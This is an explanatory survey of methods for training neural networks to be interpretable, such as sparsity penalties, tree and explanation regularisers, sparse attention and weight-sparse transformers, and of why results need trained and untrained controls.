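# Training neural networks to be interpretable, and testing the gains against untrained controls

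## What it means to train for interpretability, and why a control is needed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Engineers choose its layout and a procedure for adjusting the numbers, and after enough adjusting the network can translate a letter or write code. How it does so is mostly unknown. Models' abilities have grown faster than anyone's knowledge of how the models produce them, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls the interpretability gap.

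Most interpretability research studies what the parts of an already trained network do. A smaller line of work changes the training so that the network is easier to understand. Checking whether this worked is difficult, because untrained networks can also score well on common measures of interpretability.

Each neuron in a network does a simple calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second input drops to 0, the output is 1. A neuron's output is called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

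Much of the current work concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, and then a block of ordinary neurons, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position. For example, to close a quotation in Python code, a transformer needs attention to copy the type of quotation mark from the position where the quotation opened.

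### The combined loss

Training adjusts the weights so as to make a number called the loss small. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token. An interpretability objective adds a second quantity:

L = L_task + λR

Here L is the total that training minimises and L_task is the ordinary loss. R, the regulariser, is a number that should rise as the network gets harder to understand. λ (lambda), which the researcher sets to zero or more before training, determines how strongly R counts.

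Nearly all the difficulty is in defining R. Nobody can compute how hard a network is to understand, so researchers substitute something they can compute, such as the total size of the weights. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) fitted a small decision tree to the network's predictions and defined R as the average number of yes-or-no steps the tree needs to reach an answer.

At λ = 0 the formula describes ordinary training. Suppose training could end at either of two networks, one with a task loss of 2.0 and R = 10, the other with a task loss of 2.3 and R = 4. Their totals are 2.0 + 10λ and 2.3 + 4λ, so the simpler network has the lower total once λ passes 0.05, even though its predictions are worse. When λ is very large, the task loss hardly affects the total, and training produces a network that is simple but useless. On a small classification problem with a curved boundary,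 Wu and colleagues found that large values of λ on the usual weight penalties gave straight boundaries and poor accuracy. Their tree penalty at high λ also gave simple boundaries, but ones that could still predict well, so the choice of R matters at least as much as the setting of λ.

Unlike a penalty of this kind, a hard constraint sets an upper limit on R: minimise L_task subject to R ≤ ε. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that λ fixes the rate at which R is traded against task loss, but not the level R reaches. In their example, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero after training. Finding a λ that gave roughly that result took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one.

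Sometimes no λ works. Their toy problem is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + λ sin x instead. For any λ below 1 the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit, and for any λ above 1 it is at 0°, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At λ = 1 the two ends tie. The penalty fails because of the curve's shape, and nothing guarantees that the losses of deep networks don't have similar shapes.

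Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity as a constraint. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in their sparsest models. A stricter limit still reduces accuracy, but the researcher chooses the level of sparsity directly and can report it.

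### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in an ordinary network are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

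Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the shared number is the first minus the second. A 1 then means the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. A 0 is read as neither, which is wrong when both are present. If each feature appears independently one time in a hundred, both appear together one time in ten thousand, so the shared number is nearly as good as two separate ones. Three features can similarly share two dimensions, as arrows 120° apart. This sharing, called superposition, causes few errors when features are rare, but it makes the stored numbers hard for a person to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several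 things for other reasons.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the sharing afterwards. It is a second network, and researchers train it on the activations of the first. It turns each list of activations x into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by its entry in z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over many inputs:

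L_SAE = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt version x̂, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. A common summary of the first term is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. A latent is an item in the learned dictionary together with its activation on each input. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for one model, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. One latent in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is active on words about going back, such as "return", "circle back" and "retreat".

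The SAE loss is easy to confuse with the combined loss because they have the same form. In the SAE loss, however, λ affects only the SAE. The weights of the network under study do not change, so any sparsity is in the SAE's description of the network. Training for interpretability, by contrast, changes the network itself. Both approaches have weaknesses. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found through a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary. They also concede that their own weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best dense models, which are trained without a sparsity constraint. The two approaches can be combined by training a network to be interpretable and then fitting an SAE to it to measure the result.

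### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. For the quotation-mark problem, Gao and colleagues found a circuit in one of their sparse models whose 12 nodes and 9 connections were enough to choose the right closing mark almost every time. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer produces one signal that is positive for any quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

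Researchers test such an explanation by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero or with its average and seeing what changes. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit, performance fell badly. Both results bear on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the full network does.

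The method also works on a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran a model on the same text twice, once with one weight set to zero, and compared the predictions at every token. For one weight in a model trained on simple stories, the differences clustered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

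### Scoring a description automatically

A person can check nine connections by hand, but not tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for single neurons. A language model reads passages in which the unit is active and writes a short description of the unit. A language model then uses the description to predict where the unit is active, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well it does this.

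The score has three main forms. An example from EleutherAI, a research group that has published open-source tools for this scoring, illustrates all three. It is a latent that is active on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "won't".

In simulation, the original form, the language model predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A good simulator would put a high number on "stop" in "don't stop" and zeros elsewhere. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and in EleutherAI's tests its prompts were about thirty times as long as those for the other two forms. Even a description as loose as "the word stop" can still get a high correlation.

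In detection, the language model sees whole passages, some with the latent active and some without, and picks out those where it is active, instead of making a prediction for each token. With the loose description, it would wrongly pick "the bus stop". The test can only catch that mistake if it includes such a passage, and EleutherAI notes that randomly drawn passages are a weak test for descriptions that are too broad.

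Fuzzing marks tokens in each passage and has the language model judge whether the marks are in the right place. In "please don't stop", the mark belongs on "stop" rather than "please". Paulo and colleagues found that, among the scores that need less compute than simulation, fuzzing tracks it most closely. They also observe that a description that names the right tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both.

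None of the three captures what a unit is for. OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the Bills paper, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might help the network capitalise the next word or count sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would score well in either case.

### The two questions behind a claimed gain

Suppose a team trains a network with an interpretability objective, fits an SAE and reports an average fuzzing score of 0.85, where chance is 0.5. That score alone doesn't show whether a network trained without the objective would have scored lower, or whether a network with random weights would also have reached 0.85.

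A trained control, which is a network trained in the same way but without the interpretability objective, shows whether the objective helped. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared two story models alike in architecture, one sparse and one dense. About 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights had a description that held up on new text, against 1.5% for the dense model. Gao and colleagues also compared models with similar prediction loss, which matters because a weaker model may look simpler merely by doing less.

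But a trained control cannot show that the gain depends on anything learned. Each neuron in a sparse network has only a few inputs, which alone might make the neuron easier to describe, whatever the values of the remaining weights. A dense control lacks this advantage, so the effect of the wiring would look like a gain from the training objective.

Testing whether learning mattered requires an untrained control, which is the same architecture with random weights, put through the same analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control by analogy with a 2009 neuroscience demonstration, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to predict emotion. A random network is the equivalent of the salmon. It can still pass a scoring test because random weights turn the same token into similar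 activations wherever it appears. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "stop" in a network that has learned nothing about the word, and the description "the word stop" will be accurate and score well.

This inflates scores more for some methods than for others. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reads features from single dimensions without a sparse autoencoder, reports a clear gap.

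Even a wide gap over random weights doesn't show whether the objective helped. If the network with the objective scores 0.85, its random twin 0.60, and an ordinary trained network also 0.85, then learning raised the score considerably and the objective added nothing. If the random twin instead scores 0.85 and the ordinary network 0.70, with the objective network still at 0.85, then the objective's constraint raised the score and learning did not. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, makes the two comparisons separately. It uses random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. To test the effect of the training data, it compares models that went through the same training on stories and on code.

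The untrained control has to match the trained network's wiring. If training left only one weight in a thousand nonzero, the control needs random values in an equally sparse layout, because a dense random network would differ in its wiring as well as in its lack of training.

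## Objectives that act on explanations, activations and modules

Researchers have defined the regulariser R in many ways. The earliest versions used only the network's outputs, penalising the network when a simple explanation failed to match them. Later ones act inside the network, on how many neurons are active at once, which tokens attention links together, or how the neurons fall into groups. For all of them, R has to change smoothly as the weights change, because training follows the slope of the loss. Most natural measures of simplicity, such as the number of steps in a decision tree, change in jumps. Most methods therefore train on a smooth approximation of the measure, and some of their failures occur because the approximation doesn't match the measure.

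### Penalties on how well a simple explanation fits

Tree regularisation, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2017, penalises a network according to how many steps a decision tree needs to imitate it. Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally rearranges it, which gives training no gradient to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore used a second, small network to predict the number of steps from all the weights of the first. They trained it on snapshots of those weights, each paired with the true count, and updated it as the first network trained. Its predictions change smoothly with the weights, so they provide a gradient for training.

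On medical prediction tasks for sepsis and HIV, the method produced networks that small decision trees could imitate, without losing predictive power. It seems hard to scale to a language model, because the second network needs one input for every weight in the first. The tree matches the network's outputs on the data, but the network may compute them in a quite different way.

A tree of this kind has to imitate the network on every input. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020), Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues sought only a simple explanation that holds near each input. Their method, ExpO, builds on LIME, a popular tool for explaining single predictions. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. For a house-price model, the formula might add 0.2 to the predicted price for each extra unit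 on the "rooms" scale. If the network's output curves sharply around that house, no linear formula fits and the explanation misleads.

ExpO adds the misfit to the loss. For each training example, it samples random points nearby, runs the network on them, fits the best linear formula to the outputs and penalises the average squared error. Suppose the input has one feature and the sampled points are −1, 0 and 1. If the network outputs −1, 0 and 1, a straight line fits perfectly and the penalty is zero. If it outputs 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at two thirds and the penalty is about 0.22. The best-fitting line has an exact formula in terms of the outputs, so training can use the gradient of the error without a second network. The fit needs at least as many sampled points as the input has features, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore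 also tested a version that needs less computation because it varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

ExpO improved explanations with almost no loss of accuracy. On seven regression problems, Plumb and colleagues found that it often reduced the misfit of explanations on new data by more than half. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed about the same on the others. On the task of predicting patient deaths from hospital records, accuracy did not change and the explanation scores improved by at least half. The usual L1 and L2 penalties, which push weights towards zero, had no such effect on explanations. This makes sense because a formula doesn't need small coefficients to be linear.

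They also ran a user study. Participants saw a house's features, with the names hidden, and LIME's estimate of how far changing each one would move the predicted price. They had to bring the prediction into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a fresh explanation after every step. Each participant did this with an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side. The researchers recruited 60 people online and kept 54, after dropping those with extremely long rounds, who had probably clicked at random. On average, participants needed 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the ordinary network said it got them to the target faster. Plumb and colleagues suspect its erratic responses sometimes moved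 the prediction into the target range by luck.

The task suits ExpO, since participants had to predict the effect of one small change, and the penalty rewards explanations that predict such effects reliably. Even so, the study measured what people could do with the explanations, which is better evidence than a fidelity score. Fidelity means little unless accuracy is reported with it. A network that ignores its input and always returns the same number has perfect fidelity, because a flat line fits it exactly. A network with small random weights would probably score well too, since its output is nearly linear over short distances.

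Tree regularisation and ExpO can also conflict. A decision tree's output is flat between sudden jumps, and a straight line fits a jump badly. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explained a decision tree poorly on the housing data, even though a person can read a small tree directly. A network trained to resemble a tree may therefore score worse on ExpO's measure, and "interpretable" here only means easy to explain with a particular kind of explanation.

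### Penalties on activations

Much research on the internals of neural networks assumes that a neuron is easier to understand if it responds to only one thing, and that training neurons to do so will not hurt the network. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested part of this assumption in *Selectivity considered harmful*. For each neuron in an image classifier, they took its average activation on the class it responded to most and its average on all other classes, then divided the difference by the sum. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Because this measure is smooth, they could add it directly to the loss, with a weight that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

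Rewarding class selectivity lowered test accuracy in every model and dataset tested, while penalising it often did not reduce accuracy. In one network trained on small photographs, the penalty cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and in another, test accuracy rose by more than 2%. However, class selectivity only measures how strongly a neuron favours one output class. A neuron that responds to fur is easy to understand, but it has low selectivity because it is active for dogs, cats and bears alike. The result is therefore evidence against training neurons to match the output classes, but it leaves open whether neurons can match more general features with little loss of accuracy.

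Sparsity penalties encourage a network to keep few neurons active, without specifying what each neuron should respond to. The most familiar is L1, the sum of the activations' absolute values. Its slope is the same for small and large activations, so it keeps pushing small ones until they reach zero. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, applied such a penalty to the second-to-last layer of four image classifiers. They then collected the 50 images that activated each neuron most and used a separate vision model to measure how similar the images were. They call the average similarity "clarity". To measure polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, they split the images into two clusters and measured the distance between the clusters. In their user studies, measures of this kind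 correlated at above 0.74 with people's judgements.

With the penalty on, clarity rose in all four networks, for example from 45.0% to 60.2% in ResNet-34 and from 41.8% to 52.1% in VGG-13. Polysemanticity fell substantially in two of the networks, from 91.5% to 67.0% in ResNet-34 for example, but barely changed in the other two. Dreyer and colleagues report no accuracy figures alongside these scores, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown. They also excluded neurons that contributed almost nothing to any prediction. A strong sparsity penalty probably creates more of these neurons, in which case the averages with and without it cover different proportions of the network.

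Another weakness of L1 is that training can lower the penalty somewhat just by shrinking the activations, without making any neuron more specific. If a layer's activations all halve and the next layer's weights all double, the network computes the same thing, but the penalty is half as large. A second penalty on the size of the weights limits this shrinking.

A similar loophole affected the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2022. SoLU replaces the function that each neuron applies to its summed input, and adds no penalty term. A softmax turns the inputs across a layer into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest inputs taking most of the total, and SoLU multiplies each input by its share. The function is smooth, so training needs no stand-in. People who judged neurons without knowing which model they came from found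 more of them understandable in SoLU models. These models predicted about as well as ordinary ones, but only with a normalisation layer added after SoLU.

The normalisation layer after SoLU can restore the patterns that SoLU suppresses. Take a layer of 100 neurons and two input patterns with the same overall length. In the first, one neuron has an input of 10 and the rest have 0. SoLU leaves that neuron almost unchanged, at 9.96. In the second, 25 neurons have an input of 2 and the rest have 0. This pattern is spread over many neurons, as superposition tends to produce, and SoLU nearly wipes it out by multiplying each of the 25 inputs by a softmax weight of under 3%, which leaves outputs of only 0.057. The normalisation layer then subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation, which raises those outputs to 1.73 each, so the next layer receives the spread-out pattern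 at full strength.

Anyone looking only at SoLU's outputs would see values near zero and conclude that nothing was there. The loophole is open only on inputs where no neuron dominates, because one strong output raises the standard deviation and keeps the faint ones faint. But a network can still use it to keep some features in single neurons, where people find them, and the rest in faint combinations. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) recounts that Elhage and colleagues warned in the SoLU paper that lower activations can mask neurons with several meanings instead of eliminating them. So the features were probably hidden, at least in part, and counting understandable neurons would not have revealed this.

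The Sparse Transformer, published in October 2026, closes this loophole by setting activations to exactly zero, which no rescaling can undo. After the ReLU, TopK keeps the K largest activations in the layer and sets the rest to zero. The main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer are active at any token. Its weights are dense, unlike those of the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. The model was small even by 2023 standards and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model.

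TopK's selection is all-or-nothing, but gradients still flow through the eight neurons it keeps. The others get no update on that token, so a neuron that never makes the top eight never changes and stays useless. To prevent this, Korznikov and colleagues checked every 1,000 steps for neurons that were almost never active and gave them new random weights. At the end of training, 3.5% of neurons were still dead in the main model, compared with 22.9% in a version twice as wide.

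They scored 100 randomly chosen neurons by detection, using 20 new passages per neuron, with the neuron active in half of them. They also trained dense models of several widths on the same data.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Auto-interpretability score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 (0.51–0.61) |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 (0.55–0.65) |
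| Dense, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 (0.61–0.72) |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 (0.82–0.91) |

These are good trained controls. The dense model of the same width shows that extra neurons account for only a small part of the gain, and the one with the same loss shows that the sparse model isn't easier to describe merely because it predicts worse. The table also shows that a dense model needs 1,024 neurons per layer to predict as well as the sparse model does with 8,192, so sparsity required eight times the width. Korznikov and colleagues give a more favourable estimate. Across their 35 models, loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is the width and K the number of active neurons. By that formula, a model that goes from 64 active neurons to eight needs only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. Both figures can be right, since most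 of the extra width may be needed to offset having any limit on active neurons, rather than to offset tightening it.

All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the intervals in the table account for the choice of neurons but not for variation between training runs. A more serious omission is that nobody scored a TopK network with random weights, in which neurons tied to single words could score well without any learning. Several of the neurons that Korznikov and colleagues display respond to single words, especially in the first layer. Others would be hard to get by chance, such as one in the third layer that is active where a story states its moral. An untrained control would show how much of the 0.866 comes from each kind of neuron.

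The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons over 16 prompts. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons on their own reproduce 96% of that probability, and ablating them cuts it to a fifth of its original value. They include neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", one for a character's hunger, and later ones that promote "eat" directly. Some circuits were sufficient but not necessary. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but the model kept 90% of its confidence when the researchers ablated them, so other neurons must also support that prediction. Korznikov and colleagues did not extract circuits from the dense models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

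Because the meanings of the sparse model's neurons were known, the researchers could also observe superposition appearing. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed words for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This fits the idea that neurons take on several meanings when a network has too few of them, and it helps explain why the sparse model has to be so wide.

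The same layer served as a test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its output is by construction a sum of eight known directions, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to recover. On average, the SAE direction closest to each true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. SAEs can evidently reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

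### Sparse attention after pretraining

All of these methods train the network from the start, which most people who want to study a large language model cannot do. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (December 2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues showed that attention in an already trained model can be made sparser. In an ordinary transformer, each token takes in at least a little from every earlier token, because the attention weights are never exactly zero. An L1 penalty on these weights would have no effect, since they always add up to one.

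Draye and colleagues put a gate on every link between two tokens. Each gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on how well the tokens match. Attention already computes this match score as the dot product of the query and key vectors, and a logistic function converts it to a probability. A score of 0 gives an even chance, and a score of −6 opens the gate about once in 400 times. The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is differentiable because it is the sum of these probabilities. The random choice is not differentiable, so training uses a standard approximation of it to compute gradients. When the model runs, a shut gate blocks its link completely.

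They did not pick a penalty weight by hand. They minimised the number of open gates subject to a limit on the ordinary loss, as in the constrained approach that Ramirez and colleagues recommend:

minimise E[open gates] subject to L_task ≤ τ

In practice, training minimizes the sum E[open gates] + λ(L_task − τ) and adjusts λ automatically. The weight λ rises while the task loss is above the limit τ, which gives priority to prediction, and falls once the loss is below τ, which increases the pressure towards sparsity. When one model's loss jumped partway through training, this adjustment reduced the pressure towards sparsity until the model recovered.

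The loss limits were slightly above the original models' losses, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, an average of fewer than one per token, and OLMo kept 0.44%. OLMo's results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The process took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 chip, so an academic group can afford it.

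A toy example shows how sparse attention can make a model easier to interpret. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention. Both got the sums right. In the ordinary model, attention spread over nearly all the tokens in a pattern that nobody could follow. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits it had to add and then, if there was a carry, to the carry.

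In the language models, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the separate copying units within a layer) that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a letter sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens. The reduction in links is partly a direct result of the penalty, because a model with 0.22% of its links left can't have many in any circuit. The reduction in heads is smaller but is better evidence, because the penalty acts on heads only indirectly.

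The comparison lacks a proper trained control, which would have had the same further training as the sparse GPT-2 but with the gates left open. The sparse model was trained for another 1.2 million steps on passages of 64 tokens, while the dense model was the original GPT-2 with no extra training. Draye and colleagues did train dense and sparse versions of another model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, on the same additional text, but they compared only how well the two retrieved facts from long passages. Both scored about 92%, which supports the claim that sparsity reduces performance very little but is not evidence about circuits.

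The sparse model also computes differently from the original. About 40 to 50% of the heads that mattered most in one version of GPT-2 also mattered most in the other. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for heads paired at random. Draye and colleagues regard this as a success, since they wanted training to reorganise the computation. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the original GPT-2 copies a letter, because a circuit in the sparse version may not exist in the original. The MLP layers also remain dense, so a short list of heads explains where information moves but not how the model then processes it.

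### Penalties on modules and concepts

A large program is easier to understand when its parts do separate jobs. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) asked whether neural networks have such parts and whether training can encourage them. He treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. A network is clusterable if its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

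The measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when the groups are well separated. Each group contributes the total strength of the connections that leave it divided by the total strength of all connections attached to its neurons, and the n-cut is the sum of these contributions. A connection inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. Suppose two groups each have internal connections of total strength 9, and connections of total strength 2 run between them. Each group contributes 2/20, so the n-cut is 0.2. If the internal strengths are 5 and the strength between the groups is 10, each contributes 10/20 and the n-cut is 1.

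An n-cut can't be interpreted on its own, because spectral clustering, the algorithm that searches for a good division, will find a fairly good one even among random weights. Filan therefore compared each trained network with two kinds of control. The first was a set of randomly initialised networks, the untrained control. The second was a set of copies of the trained network with the weights shuffled at random within each layer. The shuffled copies are needed because training also changes the overall spread of the weights, for instance by making a few very large, and a few large weights might produce groups wherever they happened to fall. Shuffling keeps the same values but changes their positions, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than nearly all of its shuffled copies, the arrangement of the weights must matter.

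Trained networks were typically more clusterable than random ones and often more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves. The second result is weaker, and it suggests that in some networks the apparent structure came from the sizes of the weights alone. For heavily pruned networks, Filan added a stricter shuffle that moves only the nonzero weights. An ordinary shuffle destroys the pattern of connections that pruning leaves, while the stricter one preserves that pattern and tests only how the large and small weights are arranged within it. The studies of activation and attention sparsity had no comparable control.

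The n-cut is hard to use directly as a penalty because assigning neurons to groups is an all-or-nothing choice. Spectral clustering avoids this problem by using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the connection strengths. The sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut of any division into k groups. These eigenvalues generally change smoothly with the weights, so a penalty can act on them without fixing the groups in advance. Filan tried both a clusterability regulariser and starting weights that were already clustered, and reports some success for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network. Clusterability also rose with pruning and with dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training.

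A low n-cut shows that a network divides into groups of neurons, but not what each group does or whether the groups do separate jobs. Filan therefore tested the groups by ablation. Removing a group hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer, and it was easier to find an image that activated a whole group at once. Some groups failed these tests, however, and the groups did not seem to specialise in particular classes of image. He also built datasets in several ways, such as stacking two images in separate colour channels, but found no simple rule for which ones led to clusterable networks.

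The last approach starts from a list of existing human concepts. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) noticed that neurons covered many different concepts in well-trained image classifiers but clustered together in badly trained ones. They turned this observation into a regulariser. CLIP-Dissect scores how similar each neuron's activations are to each word in a list, such as "plane", "stairs" and "striped". A language model's text encoder represents each word as a point in space, and each neuron's position is an average of these points, weighted heavily towards the words most similar to it. The penalty is the distance from each word to its nearest neuron, averaged over all the words. Khan and colleagues used a smooth similarity function because the measure in older tools, overlap between image regions, has no usable gradient.

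They trained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 to recognise scenes in photographs, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy rose slightly in both, from 47.5% to 48.3% in ResNet-18 and from 49.1% to 49.3% in ResNet-50, though the ResNet-50 difference is within the noise. The distance from words to neurons fell in both, as intended. The number of neurons with a clear concept rose from about 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but fell by a third in ResNet-50, from about 544 to 361.

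The form of the penalty may explain the fall. The penalty depends only on the neuron nearest to each word, so once one neuron is close to "stairs", the rest can respond to anything. A network can therefore cover more concepts while fewer of its neurons have a clear one. Even the gain in ResNet-18 needs some caution, because the same kind of similarity score was the penalty during training and the measure afterwards. Khan and colleagues used different images for the two, which rules out the simplest form of overfitting, but training could still have raised the CLIP-Dissect score in ways that a person would not recognise as clearer neurons.

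In another experiment, they trained a network, removed 40% of its weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and repeated the cycle. After each reset, before any retraining, they counted the neurons with a clear concept. The count rose over the rounds, mostly because more neurons responded to simple things like colours. Training had influenced only which weights were zero, so this network is not a true untrained control. But it shows that a pattern of zeros can make neurons look more interpretable without any learning in the remaining weights.

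## Training with most weights set to zero

Khan and colleagues removed weights from an image classifier and found, as a side effect, more neurons that represented a clear concept. Gao and colleagues built a training method around removing weights. They trained transformers much like GPT-2 with nearly every weight set to zero, then measured how small a part of each network could perform a simple task. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels, per token. They were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by language models, including 10 billion tokens that were especially simple and repetitive.

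### The training step

Each step begins as in ordinary training. AdamW, a standard optimiser, uses the gradient of the loss to adjust every entry of every weight matrix. The method then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has the four entries 0.90, −0.06, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. The optimiser changes them to 0.89, −0.05, 0.07 and 0.01. The third entry is now larger in magnitude than the second, so the matrix becomes 0.89, 0, 0.07 and 0, and one connection has replaced another. This can happen because the optimiser updates the zeros too. Training therefore searches for a good set of connections as well as for their strengths.

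The network starts out dense. The number of weights it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays fixed. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. As the limit tightens, the learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from tightening the limit gradually unless the learning rate rose in this way.

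The limit also covers the token embeddings and biases. The main exception is a dense table with one number for each pair of tokens, which adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. The table stores how often one token follows another. These frequencies are easy to understand, and representing them without the table would use up scarce nonzero weights.

Activations are less sparse than weights. At several points in each layer, the model keeps the quarter of values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

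Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which is closer to the λR form. This gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. With strong penalties, training often switched off all the weights, after which the model could not learn any further.

### Why few connections should discourage superposition

Weights are attractive to interpret because each one describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out. But superposition makes them hard to interpret in a dense network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Gao and colleagues, describes an alternative, which is to train a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each, in the hope that it will be simpler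 from the start.

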